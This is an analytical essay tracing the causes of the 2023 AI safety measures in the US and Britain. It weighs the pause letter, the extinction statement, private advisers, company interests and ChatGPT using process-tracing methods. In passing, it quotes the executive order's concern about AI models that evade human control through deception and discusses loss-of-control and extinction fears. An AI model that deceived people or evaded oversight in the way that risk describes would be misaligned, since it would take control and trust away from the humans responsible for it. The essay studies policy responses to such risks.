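# What caused the AI policy surge of 2023: public alarm, private advice or ChatGPT

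## The measures of 2023 and how their causes can be tested

Between July and November 2023, the US and British governments took three measures on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. In July, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of instructions and required developers of the largest models to report to the government. On 1 November, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

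People who were close to these events disagree about what caused them. Some credit the open letters and press coverage of that spring, others credit the advisers who briefed officials privately, and others think governments would have acted anyway once ChatGPT had made AI famous. Anyone with money or time to spend on AI policy has to choose between campaigning in public and advising in private, and 2023 is the obvious year to learn from.

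### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). These were the main events of 2023:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
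| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, publishes the "pause letter", which asks for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 29 March | A British white paper leaves AI to existing regulators |
| 24 April | Britain announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 4 May | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies at the White House |
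| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes the "extinction statement", one sentence ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| 7 June | Sunak announces that Britain will host a summit on AI safety |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
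| 30 October | Biden signs the executive order |
| 1–2 November | The Bletchley summit |

The voluntary commitments were not legally binding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to test their models before release, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

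The executive order was much broader. It directed agencies to work on issues ranging from discrimination and workers' rights to the government's own use of AI. Its reporting rule required developers to tell the government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI carried near-term and long-term risks and that the makers of powerful systems were responsible for their safety. They did not try to agree on enforceable rules (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, TIME). Sunak announced that companies would give governments early access to their models for testing, and that Britain's Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

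### Four explanations

On the public-alarm account, scientists and campaigners made the danger impossible for politicians to ignore. Ministers seldom act on a technical subject until newspapers and voters take an interest, and in the spring of 2023 some of the most eminent AI researchers warned in public that the technology might cause human extinction. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) hold a version of this view in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, writing that the expert warnings "triggered rapid political action" and naming the executive order and the summit as the result.

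People who favour the private advice explanation accept that the public was alarmed but doubt that this alarm produced the measures. A worried minister still needs somebody to explain what to do, and few officials in 2023 knew the technology well enough to write a rule about it. On this view, the decisive people were those who supplied briefings and draft text or worked in government on secondment. Many had ties to officials from before ChatGPT. Some had money from Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of policy work on AI risk, and belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many give priority to catastrophic risks. This can be called quiet lobbying if the term includes advice that no law would require anyone to register.

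Another possible cause is the companies' own interest. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Perrigo at Bletchley that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", and expected regulation that would entrench the companies further. A company executive would explain the same interest more kindly, saying that rules were coming and it was sensible to ask early for ones that a responsible firm could accept and that its rivals would also have to follow.

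The last explanation is that ChatGPT alone caused the surge. On this view, a product that 100 million people took up within months would have put AI on every government's agenda, and the measures would have followed, even if nobody had written a letter or briefed an official. This is easy to confuse with the weaker claim, which hardly anyone disputes, that ChatGPT began the chain of events leading to the measures. Perrigo wrote that ChatGPT's viral appeal "breathed life into a formerly-niche school of thought" about existential risk, and also that it prompted policymakers to consider regulation. If ChatGPT influenced policymakers by way of that school, then the letters were a link in the chain.

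More than one of the four explanations for 2023 can be true. Zaks (2017) writes in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement. In the same month they met Sunak and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Three people with a company interest thus contributed to public alarm and gave private advice within a week.

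The rival explanations can still be kept apart in such a case. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, take two motives that might both have moved a president and set out five positions, from "predominantly" one motive, through "both in relatively equal measure", to predominantly the other. With positions like these, the claim that a measure owed something to alarm but more to advice is specific enough to be wrong. Fairfield and Charman admit that the boundaries are hard to draw, including how much counts as "mostly", and for 2023 this would be very hard. Still, using such a scale is better than asking which single cause was the real one.

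### Whether, when and what

Much of the disagreement goes away if we explain separately why a government acted at all, why it acted when it did (in June, say, rather than the following spring), and why it chose what to put in the measure. Each may have its own cause.

Britain's Taskforce may have been created for one reason and turned towards safety for another. The government first presented the Taskforce's £100 million as a way to secure "sovereign capabilities" and the broad adoption of safe and reliable models, which was mostly a programme for growth. Ritchie and colleagues record that by the summer Sunak's government had shifted its focus towards safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter, in charge.

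The content of a measure is often its most informative part. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, argues that different causes can produce the same general kind of outcome but will typically produce different details. The opening section of the American order, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs along with risks to national security. ChatGPT's popularity could account for most of that list. But the order also defines "dual-use foundation model" to cover models that could help a novice make biological weapons, or that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Few people who used a chatbot in the spring of 2023 came away worried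 that it would evade human control. Somebody who had thought about that risk helped write the phrase, or at least the drafters had been reading the work of people who had.

The drafters could still have picked up the idea from a newspaper, a company or a friend at a think tank. Wang's method also relies on the assumption, which seems reasonable, that officials would not have come up with the phrase themselves.

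### Process tracing

Political scientists use a method called process tracing, a disciplined version of how historians and detectives reason. The researcher takes a single event, sets out the rival explanations, works out what evidence each should have left along the way, and looks for that evidence.

The standard vocabulary for testing causes comes from Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT. The Journalist's Resource published his memo on method as *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*. Van Evera calls a prediction certain if the explanation allows no other outcome, and unique if no other known explanation makes the same prediction. Two of the resulting tests matter most for 2023.

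A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique, so failing it rules an explanation out, while passing it lends the explanation little support. Van Evera's example is whether a murder suspect was in town on the day of the murder. A suspect who was elsewhere is innocent, but being in town is only weak evidence of guilt because many other people were there too.

A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect found holding a smoking gun over the body is very probably guilty, but a suspect without one may have thrown it away. Passing the test therefore strongly supports a hypothesis, but failing it weakens the hypothesis only a little.

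The public-alarm account requires that the officials who made the decision knew of the warnings when they made it. A dated memo in which one of them gives the extinction statement as the reason for calling a meeting would be strong evidence for this account. The private-advice account requires contact between adviser and official before the text was settled, and a draft from outside government whose odd wording appears in the final version would come close to proving it. The company explanation fails if the companies fought the measure in private and lost. The explanation that ChatGPT alone was the cause can be tested partly by looking at governments abroad that had the same chatbot but no comparable letters or advisers.

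That last kind of evidence, the details of the outcome, partly answers an old objection to the method. A researcher can fairly easily establish that a letter appeared and that an order followed. James Mahoney's *The logic of process tracing tests in the social sciences* lists establishing that one caused the other as a separate task. Wang concedes that observations from inside a single case seem badly suited to this task, since calling something a cause usually means claiming that the outcome would have been different without it. One remedy in the literature that Wang reviews is to find a similar case without the supposed cause. Wang's own remedy, which Wang calls partial, is to read the details of the outcome closely.

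### Putting numbers on a clue

Fairfield and Charman think the named tests are unnecessary. Evidence supports an explanation to a greater or lesser degree, they argue, and sorting it into types hides this. Their alternative is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for changing one's mind. In the form that compares two explanations, A and B, it reads:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

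As an example with invented figures, suppose a clause is equally likely to be the work of an outside adviser or of officials, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then somebody notices that the clause shares an unusual phrase with a paper the adviser published earlier. The chance of such an overlap might be 0.6 if the adviser drafted the clause and 0.2 if officials did, since officials read papers too. Dividing 0.6 by 0.2 gives 3, so the odds that the adviser drafted it rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. Counting gives the same result. Of 100 clauses drafted by advisers, 60 would show the overlap, and of 100 drafted by officials, 20 would, so advisers drafted 60 of the 80 clauses with an overlap.

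The starting odds matter a good deal. A sceptic who gave the adviser odds of 1 to 4 would end at 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent, after seeing the same clue. Fairfield and Charman suggest that scholars can report the ratio and let readers apply it to their own starting odds.

They also suggest measuring evidence in decibels, the scale engineers use for sound. A ratio of 3 is about 5 decibels, a clearly noticeable change in volume. Decisive evidence is around 30 decibels, or a ratio of 1,000 to 1. By that standard, much of the evidence people call a smoking gun isn't decisive. In one example they cite, Andrew Bennett, another leading writer on the method, gave a smoking-gun clue probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05. That is a ratio of 4, or 6 decibels, which they judge salient but well short of decisive.

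Weak clues can add up, and seven with a ratio of 3 each would together give more than 2,000 to 1, but only if each clue would still be surprising to somebody who already knew the others. When journalists have told a story many times, a new clue often wouldn't be. If a newspaper reports that an adviser wrote the clause, and a former official later tells an interviewer the same, the official may have got it from the newspaper. In that case the second clue has a ratio close to 1 and adds almost nothing.

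Nobody has a sound basis for assigning figures like 0.6 and 0.2 to the events of 2023, and Fairfield and Charman warn that numbers in qualitative work involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". Researchers can still apply the reasoning without numbers by asking how surprising each piece of evidence would be if the rival explanation were true. *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett's (2022) review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, recommends the book's logic even to scholars who would rather use it informally.

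### Why the order of events proves little

The warnings came in March and May 2023, and the measures from July to November. Roussel and colleagues conclude from this sequence that fear of losing control has become "a concrete driver of state policy". Their paper is mainly a game-theoretic model of when rival states would find it in their interest to halt work on superintelligence, and much in the model depends on how harmful states think a loss of control would be. To show that this perceived harm is rising, they cite the pause letter, the extinction statement and some opinion polls, then the executive order, the summit and the new safety institutes.

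The warnings came before the measures, but that order should barely change the odds that public alarm caused the measures. It would be almost as likely if ChatGPT had caused both and neither had affected the other, because a non-profit can publish a letter within days of deciding to, while a government that starts on the same morning needs months to clear a text among its departments.

The sequence does allow a hoop test. BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, gives timing as its example of such a test: a cause has to come before its effect. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for evaluators in British higher education, recommends building a timeline early to establish the order of events and identify other major events that might have shaped the outcome. Roussel and colleagues' sequence begins in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the most obvious of those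 other events.

Timing can also rule out causes. The British white paper appeared a week after the pause letter, too soon for the letter to have shaped it. So when ministers wrote there that it would be "premature" to take specific regulatory action on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT), they were not rejecting the letter. Another weakness of the dates in the table is that they are announcement dates. To have caused a measure, a warning must have come before the decision, and for most of the measures of 2023 the decision date is much harder to find than the announcement date.

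Some evidence also counts against the reading of Roussel and colleagues. Perrigo reported that on the eve of the summit Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, told guests at Google DeepMind's headquarters that "the biggest risk" was "missing out on all these incredible opportunities". Her remark suggests that fear of losing control was not the only motive, although she was speaking to the technology industry.

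### Witnesses with something to gain

Like Donelan's remark, most of the evidence on 2023 consists of accounts people gave to others of what happened. Fairfield and Charman treat the evidence in such cases as the fact that a particular source made a statement on a particular occasion, not as the truth of what was said. They imagine a president's adviser who says that Congress passed a pension reform because the president appealed to the public. If that is true, the adviser would say so. But if the president's chief of staff had bribed the members of Congress, the adviser might well say the same thing. The stronger the adviser's motive to make the statement even if it were false, the less it is worth as evidence.

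Nearly everyone who can speak about what caused the measures of 2023 has a reason to favour a particular account. Campaigners raise money on their victories, and a funder has to show its donors that its grants changed policy. Officials have reason to play down outside influence, because civil servants gain nothing by admitting that an outsider wrote the text and politicians like to take credit for ideas. Critics of the industry have a stronger case if it appears to have captured policy. These motives don't make any of them liars, but each would probably have given much the same account even if events had been fairly different.

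The scholarly accounts also come from participants, whose inside knowledge makes them worth reading. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has seven authors, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that took part in the debates the history describes. They cite a 2023 paper with Anderljung as first author for the meaning of "frontier AI regulation".

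Even plain announcements need checking. Sunak presented the companies' promise of early access as the main achievement of the summit's second day. Perrigo pointed out that Sunak had announced much the same promise in June, and did not explain what was new.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Kak accused the summit of industry capture, but also said that its scope had shifted late in the process towards nearer-term harms, and welcomed the change. A critic who wanted only to make the case for capture would have left that out, so the shift probably happened. An official's statement crediting an outsider by name would be stronger evidence than a dozen officials' denials of outside influence, and so would a campaigner's statement that the letter failed.

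### Records that remain closed

Drafts, diaries and internal emails from the time would settle many of these questions, but most are unavailable. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the public can request a president's records through the Freedom of Information Act starting five years after the president leaves office, which for Biden is 20 January 2030. A president can close certain categories for up to twelve years, including confidential advice between the president and advisers or among the advisers. The records that matter here are of this kind, so they could stay closed until January 2037. Federal departments such as Commerce have to answer requests now, but they can withhold documents that show how they reached a decision.

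In Britain, anyone can already ask the Cabinet Office, which handles requests for Downing Street's papers, for files from 2023. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, it can refuse to release papers about the making of government policy or communications between ministers, unless the public interest favours release. Even without a request, the files go to the National Archives when they are about twenty years old, so historians can expect the papers on Bletchley around 2043 or 2044.

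The closed records affect some of the four explanations more than others. Evidence of public alarm is in newspapers and opinion polls, which anyone can consult, whereas evidence of private advice is in private emails. Even if advisers had decided everything in 2023, the public record might show little sign of it, so the lack of direct evidence for private advice counts only weakly against that explanation. It doesn't count in favour either, although someone who believes in hidden influence can always say that the proof hasn't been released. Some of the evidence may never be released, since neither country's freedom of information law gives the public a right to see the files of private companies and foundations.

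## The pause letter of March 2023

The pause letter was a public appeal, so most of the evidence about it is available. Anyone can read the text, and politicians in Washington, London and Brussels responded to it within three weeks.

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but few people saw it until a week later. The Future of Life Institute had put it under embargo, and somebody shared it early on social media. Newspapers covered it on 29 March. Yoshua Bengio, the most eminent computer scientist to sign it, did so that day, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The British government published its white paper on AI the same day, so the letter was even less likely to have shaped it than the letter's official date suggests.

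### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly demanded that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

There was no agreed way to tell whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), first published on 31 March, suggested using the amount of computation used in training, so that a pause could cover every training run above some threshold.

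The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree to one quickly. It also wanted developers to work with policymakers on a list of longer-term measures:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell real content from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
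- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

Part of the letter's argument came from OpenAI, which had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast the computation used for new models grows. The institute quoted this and added, "We agree. That point is now."

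### Who signed it

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell (a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook) and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Reporters still tended to treat it as Elon Musk's letter. Fortune (2023) opened its story with Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Reuters later attributed the demand for a pause to Musk "and more than 1,000 technology figures".

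The institute's list of prominent signatories also includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three research scientists from DeepMind, but not the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Two months later, all three heads signed the extinction statement, which did not call for a halt to any of their work.

Most of the signing was over within about five weeks. Fortune counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Pranksters had added some people who never signed, and the institute had to tighten its checks. The total reached 27,565 by 5 May and passed 30,000 by September. A year after publication, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2024), still put it at more than 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*.

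### The White House's reply

On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. She replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, already addressed a number of the challenges in the letter. She added that "a comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a cohesive approach to AI, and that she had nothing to announce (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023).

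Doocy then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter asked for too little and had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". Reporters laughed, and Jean-Pierre thanked Doocy for the drama.

She was defending a position the administration already held. Her claim that a process was under way is weak evidence, because a press secretary will say that whether or not much is happening. But the Blueprint came out about eight weeks before ChatGPT, and a government is unlikely to have started a comprehensive process in the one day since the letter became public. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* described the White House as "largely on the sidelines". The laughter suggests that at the end of March a White House spokeswoman could still joke about human extinction without political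 damage.

### Two British responses

On 17 April Paul Scully, a technology minister, gave a written answer to an MP who had asked for the government's response to the letter. The answer is republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Scully cast doubt on some of the signatures and said that researchers cited in the letter had apparently raised concerns about it. He also wrote that it was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government", which seems to conflict with the letter's call for governments to impose a moratorium.

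Scully then described the white paper's plans, including a central team to monitor future risks, as "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter". Ministers had settled those plans before the letter was public, so his answer does not show a change in policy. Parallel Parliament also reproduces another question, about whether Britain would pursue a six-month pause through the UN Security Council. The government replied the same day in general terms about adapting regulation.

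Damian Collins, a Conservative MP and former technology minister, also raised the letter in the Commons on 17 April. Ritchie and colleagues' history of British policy says Collins "referred to the open letter, arguing for more proactive regulation", and quotes him as saying that the onus must be on companies to show that their systems are safe. A reader could easily conclude that he took this demand from the letter.

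The speech, in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023), doesn't support that. Collins gave the letter one sentence, as a sign of debate in the technology industry, and one more on what it implied. He then discussed AI weapons, for which he thought moratoriums might be worth considering, and the teenager Molly Russell, whose death he linked to content social media had recommended to her. The line about the onus on companies comes after this, in a passage about the white paper. He had once chaired the Commons committee on digital policy, and the argument closely resembles the one he was making about online safety.

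Nine days later, Collins made the same demand without mentioning the letter, in a debate on AI and jobs recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* (2023). Richard Thomson of the Scottish National Party talked about a false biography that ChatGPT had written of him, GPT-4's success in the American bar exam, a Goldman Sachs forecast about jobs and Italy's ban on ChatGPT. He didn't mention the letter either. One debate is a small sample, but it shows that the chatbots alone gave an MP enough to worry about.

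### The reply from the European Parliament

The fullest political response also came on 17 April, when twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit* confirms the date. The first two signatories, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, were leading the Parliament's work on the law.

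The twelve shared "some of the concerns" in the pause letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements" and did not endorse a pause. They promised rules specifically for foundation models as part of the AI Act, and called on Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a global summit on AI. They said they agreed with the letter's "core message", which they took to be the need for "significant political attention". The Reuters report, reprinted by Inquirer News as *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023), gives this phrase as "significant political action", which makes the endorsement sound stronger.

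Of the four politicians or groups, only these twelve announced a change of course. They explained that the Act covered specific high-risk uses of AI, and that they now thought powerful general-purpose systems needed rules as well. But they said the arrival of powerful AI and the public's access to it had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work", and only afterwards mentioned the pause letter, of which they "took note". A separate group of AI experts may also have influenced them. According to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023), that group had called on the EU to widen its regulation before the twelve published their text.

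The letter probably did affect how and when they spoke. Legislators don't usually publish open letters about a law they are still negotiating, and theirs was partly a reply to this one. But they added the call for a summit themselves, since the institute hadn't asked for one. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a global AI summit in London in 2018.

### What the organisers claimed

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that he was "delighted" by the Europeans' reply. He said a key goal had been "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". He thought many people had wanted to discuss the dangers but "held back for fear of being seen as paranoid Luddites".

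By September the claims were larger. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), the organisers wrote that their letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". They then listed what had happened "since then", which leaves the reader to supply the causal link. The next day, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credited the letter with making deep fears about AI more normal to express, and went straight on to the companies' commitments and to new regulation "from Europe to China". These are the effects on the two lists, with their dates and some rival causes:

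| Claimed effect | Date | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The EU strengthened its draft AI law | June 2023 | The spread of powerful AI, which the twelve legislators gave as their reason; the separate appeal from experts |
| Congress held hearings on large-scale risks | From May 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| The White House held emergency meetings | From May 2023 | The process Jean-Pierre described on 30 March |
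| Polls showed public concern | Spring and summer 2023 | Use of chatbots; later warnings, including the extinction statement |
| Companies made voluntary commitments | July 2023 | The same White House process; the companies' own interest |
| China regulated generative AI | Draft in April 2023 | ChatGPT; drafting that began before the letter |

The Chinese rules are the easiest to rule out as a response to the letter. Reuters reported on 17 April that China's internet regulator had published its draft the week before, about a fortnight after the letter became public. Officials in Beijing are very unlikely to have read an American open letter and written a regulation in that time. Reuters also reported that the Biden administration was already seeking public comment on how to hold AI systems to account, and that the European Commission had proposed the AI Act nearly two years earlier.

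Given their dates, the letter could have contributed to the other items. Its effect on the polls could be measured only if somebody had asked the same questions before 29 March, and even then it would be hard to separate from the effect of GPT-4, which had come out just two weeks earlier.

Some of the letter's supporters were less impressed by the results. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed it, complained in the institute's September article of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed. Aguirre told Axios that the voluntary commitments were "not nearly up to the task" and that the British summit was now the best hope of slowing AI down. As an organiser, he had good reason to claim the commitments as a victory, so his low opinion of them is probably sincere. Even if they were inadequate, the letter could still have helped to bring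 them about.

On the first anniversary the Future of Life Institute (2024) was upbeat again, and described a year of "unprecedented momentum".

### No laboratory paused

The letter failed to achieve its main demand, as no laboratory agreed to a pause and no government imposed one. In mid-April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. His statement suggests that OpenAI could have committed to a pause of a few months without much disruption to its plans, though it wasn't the public and verifiable commitment the signatories had asked for.

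Tegmark answered in The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, whose executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the letter, said in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that the six-month period was included "for concreteness, to get the discussion going".

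That claim was convenient once the call for a pause had failed. The organisers gave the pause itself more weight in March than they did later. In the FAQ that first appeared two days after the letter became public, the institute called a pause by the companies its "central hope". It could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and Tegmark didn't invent the second aim in September, since he had spoken to Reuters about mainstreaming the conversation in April.

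Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in the same magazine article that any company that stopped alone would lose ground to less scrupulous rivals, so an outside authority had to tell all of them to stop at once. If he is right, the letter's appeal to the laboratories was never likely to work, and what mattered was the part addressed to governments.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter was "virtue signaling" and had hurt its backers' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman's company was building large models and had an obvious interest in not pausing, but he may have been right about how some developers felt.

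### The charge of distraction

A different group of critics thought the letter had drawn attention away from the harm AI was already doing. The first work cited in the letter's footnotes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four replied within days that the letter fed hype about imaginary digital minds, when the real harms came from companies exploiting workers and deploying biased systems. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, and said they had proposed them in 2021.

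The institute answered in its FAQ that it was also worried about discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and had supported regulation to deal with them. It called the two sets of concerns "not mutually exclusive". On hype, it conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it were right.

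The political responses that spring give the critics little support. Jean-Pierre answered a question about the letter by pointing to a document on civil rights. In his speech, Collins talked about social media and, when a colleague raised discrimination, about Amazon's recruitment software, which had learned to discard women's applications. The European legislators expressly distanced themselves from the letter's alarming parts. Ministers might have been distracted later, when Britain was planning a summit on frontier AI, but in April the politicians who mentioned the letter mostly kept to subjects they already cared about.

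### How much the letter explains

The documented responses offer very little evidence that the letter caused governments to act. The White House had its Blueprint, Britain its white paper and the EU a draft law before the letter came out. None of the politicians who cited the letter in those weeks named it as the reason for a decision.

Tegmark's more modest claim, that the letter made it respectable to talk about extreme risks, is harder to test and may well be true. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor who signed the letter, similarly told Analytics India Magazine that political discussion of AI's harms had become acceptable. If the letter had this effect, some officials who had been worried in private should have started to speak up after 29 March. Their emails or later recollections might show this, but speeches by politicians who had already voiced such worries publicly wouldn't.

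The letter may also have influenced policy through its signatories. Ian Hogarth signed it, published his own warning in the Financial Times in April, and was running Britain's Taskforce by the summer. But he was also a well-connected investor, and a minister could have picked him for many reasons other than his signature.

The best evidence that the letter affected the timing of policy is the European legislators' reply, which would probably have come later, or in another form, without the letter. The difference would have been a few weeks in one parliament. No similar evidence exists for the American measures of July and October, and GPT-4 and the letter came so close together that a politician who suddenly took an interest in April could have been reacting to either.

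The measures overlap somewhat with the institute's list. The companies promised in July to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and the executive order required developers to report on the largest models. But "Stochastic Parrots" had already proposed watermarking, and OpenAI had raised the idea of limits on computation, so officials could have found both ideas elsewhere. None of the three measures includes a pause, the demand most clearly associated with the letter.

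## The extinction statement of May 2023 and public opinion

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter.

The statement made no specific demand that later measures could copy. It can therefore help explain whether and when governments acted, but hardly what they wrote.

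### Why one sentence

The idea came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, who thought one sentence would draw wider agreement than another long letter. Dan Hendrycks gave the New York Times much the same reason. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) quotes him as not wanting "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would have diluted the message. Experts who disagreed about the nature of the danger or about the remedy could still sign.

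The one-sentence statement compares priorities and gives no probability. A signatory might have thought extinction likely within a decade, or so unlikely that it merely justified some precautions. But many people took the statement as a claim about the size of the risk. The Center for AI Safety encouraged this reading with the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

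The sentence came with a preamble more than twice as long, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the center wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern.

In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Ten executives may each worry about extinction but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish to the other nine. Telling them one at a time that some colleagues agree would help a little, but publishing all ten names together helps much more, because each then knows that the others have seen the list too. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed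 their concerns only in private.

The center also had politicians in mind. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, it said it hoped to bring extreme risks "further into the overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss in politics without seeming radical. It stated this aim on the day of publication, before anyone knew how governments would respond.

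### Private approaches to the signatories

The center gathered its most important signatures privately. Roose reports that it first showed the sentence to a few eminent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and that the text then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, wrote for Australia's ABC that the center had published the statement "after convincing major industry players" to speak out. If Hendrycks is right about their private views, the center only had to persuade them to speak, which is much easier than changing their minds.

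The center confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact, so it avoided the prank signatures that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute in March. The signatories included the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons, but nobody from Meta's leadership. A few politicians also signed, among them the American congressman Ted Lieu and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

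People who favour campaigning and people who favour private advice can both claim credit for the statement. It was a public document, written for newspapers, but most of its force came from a few prominent signatories, whom an organisation has to approach directly. The two sides also shared a funder. Open Philanthropy, which paid for private advice, had granted the center more than $5 million the year before, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, signed the statement.

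Officials who dealt with the AI companies would have found little new in the statement of 30 May. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been to the White House earlier that month. On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and asked for regulation. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues proposed an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the statement was news to most reporters and voters, and once reporters had read it, officials had to answer questions about it.

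Signing required almost nothing of the companies. An executive who feared extinction would have signed, but so would one who wanted to look responsible, or who hoped for a licensing system that would keep smaller rivals out, which is roughly what critics such as Timnit Gebru suspected. Because sincere and self-interested executives were about equally likely to sign, the signatures are weak evidence of their motives. Meta's absence is weak evidence too. Meta was sharing its models with outside researchers and stood to lose from licences, but its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had also argued for years that such fears were misplaced.

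### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton's warning is harder to attribute to business interest. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and LeCun for the work on neural networks behind modern AI. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had left Google. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. At 75, he gave up less by leaving than a younger employee would have, but he had nothing obvious to gain.

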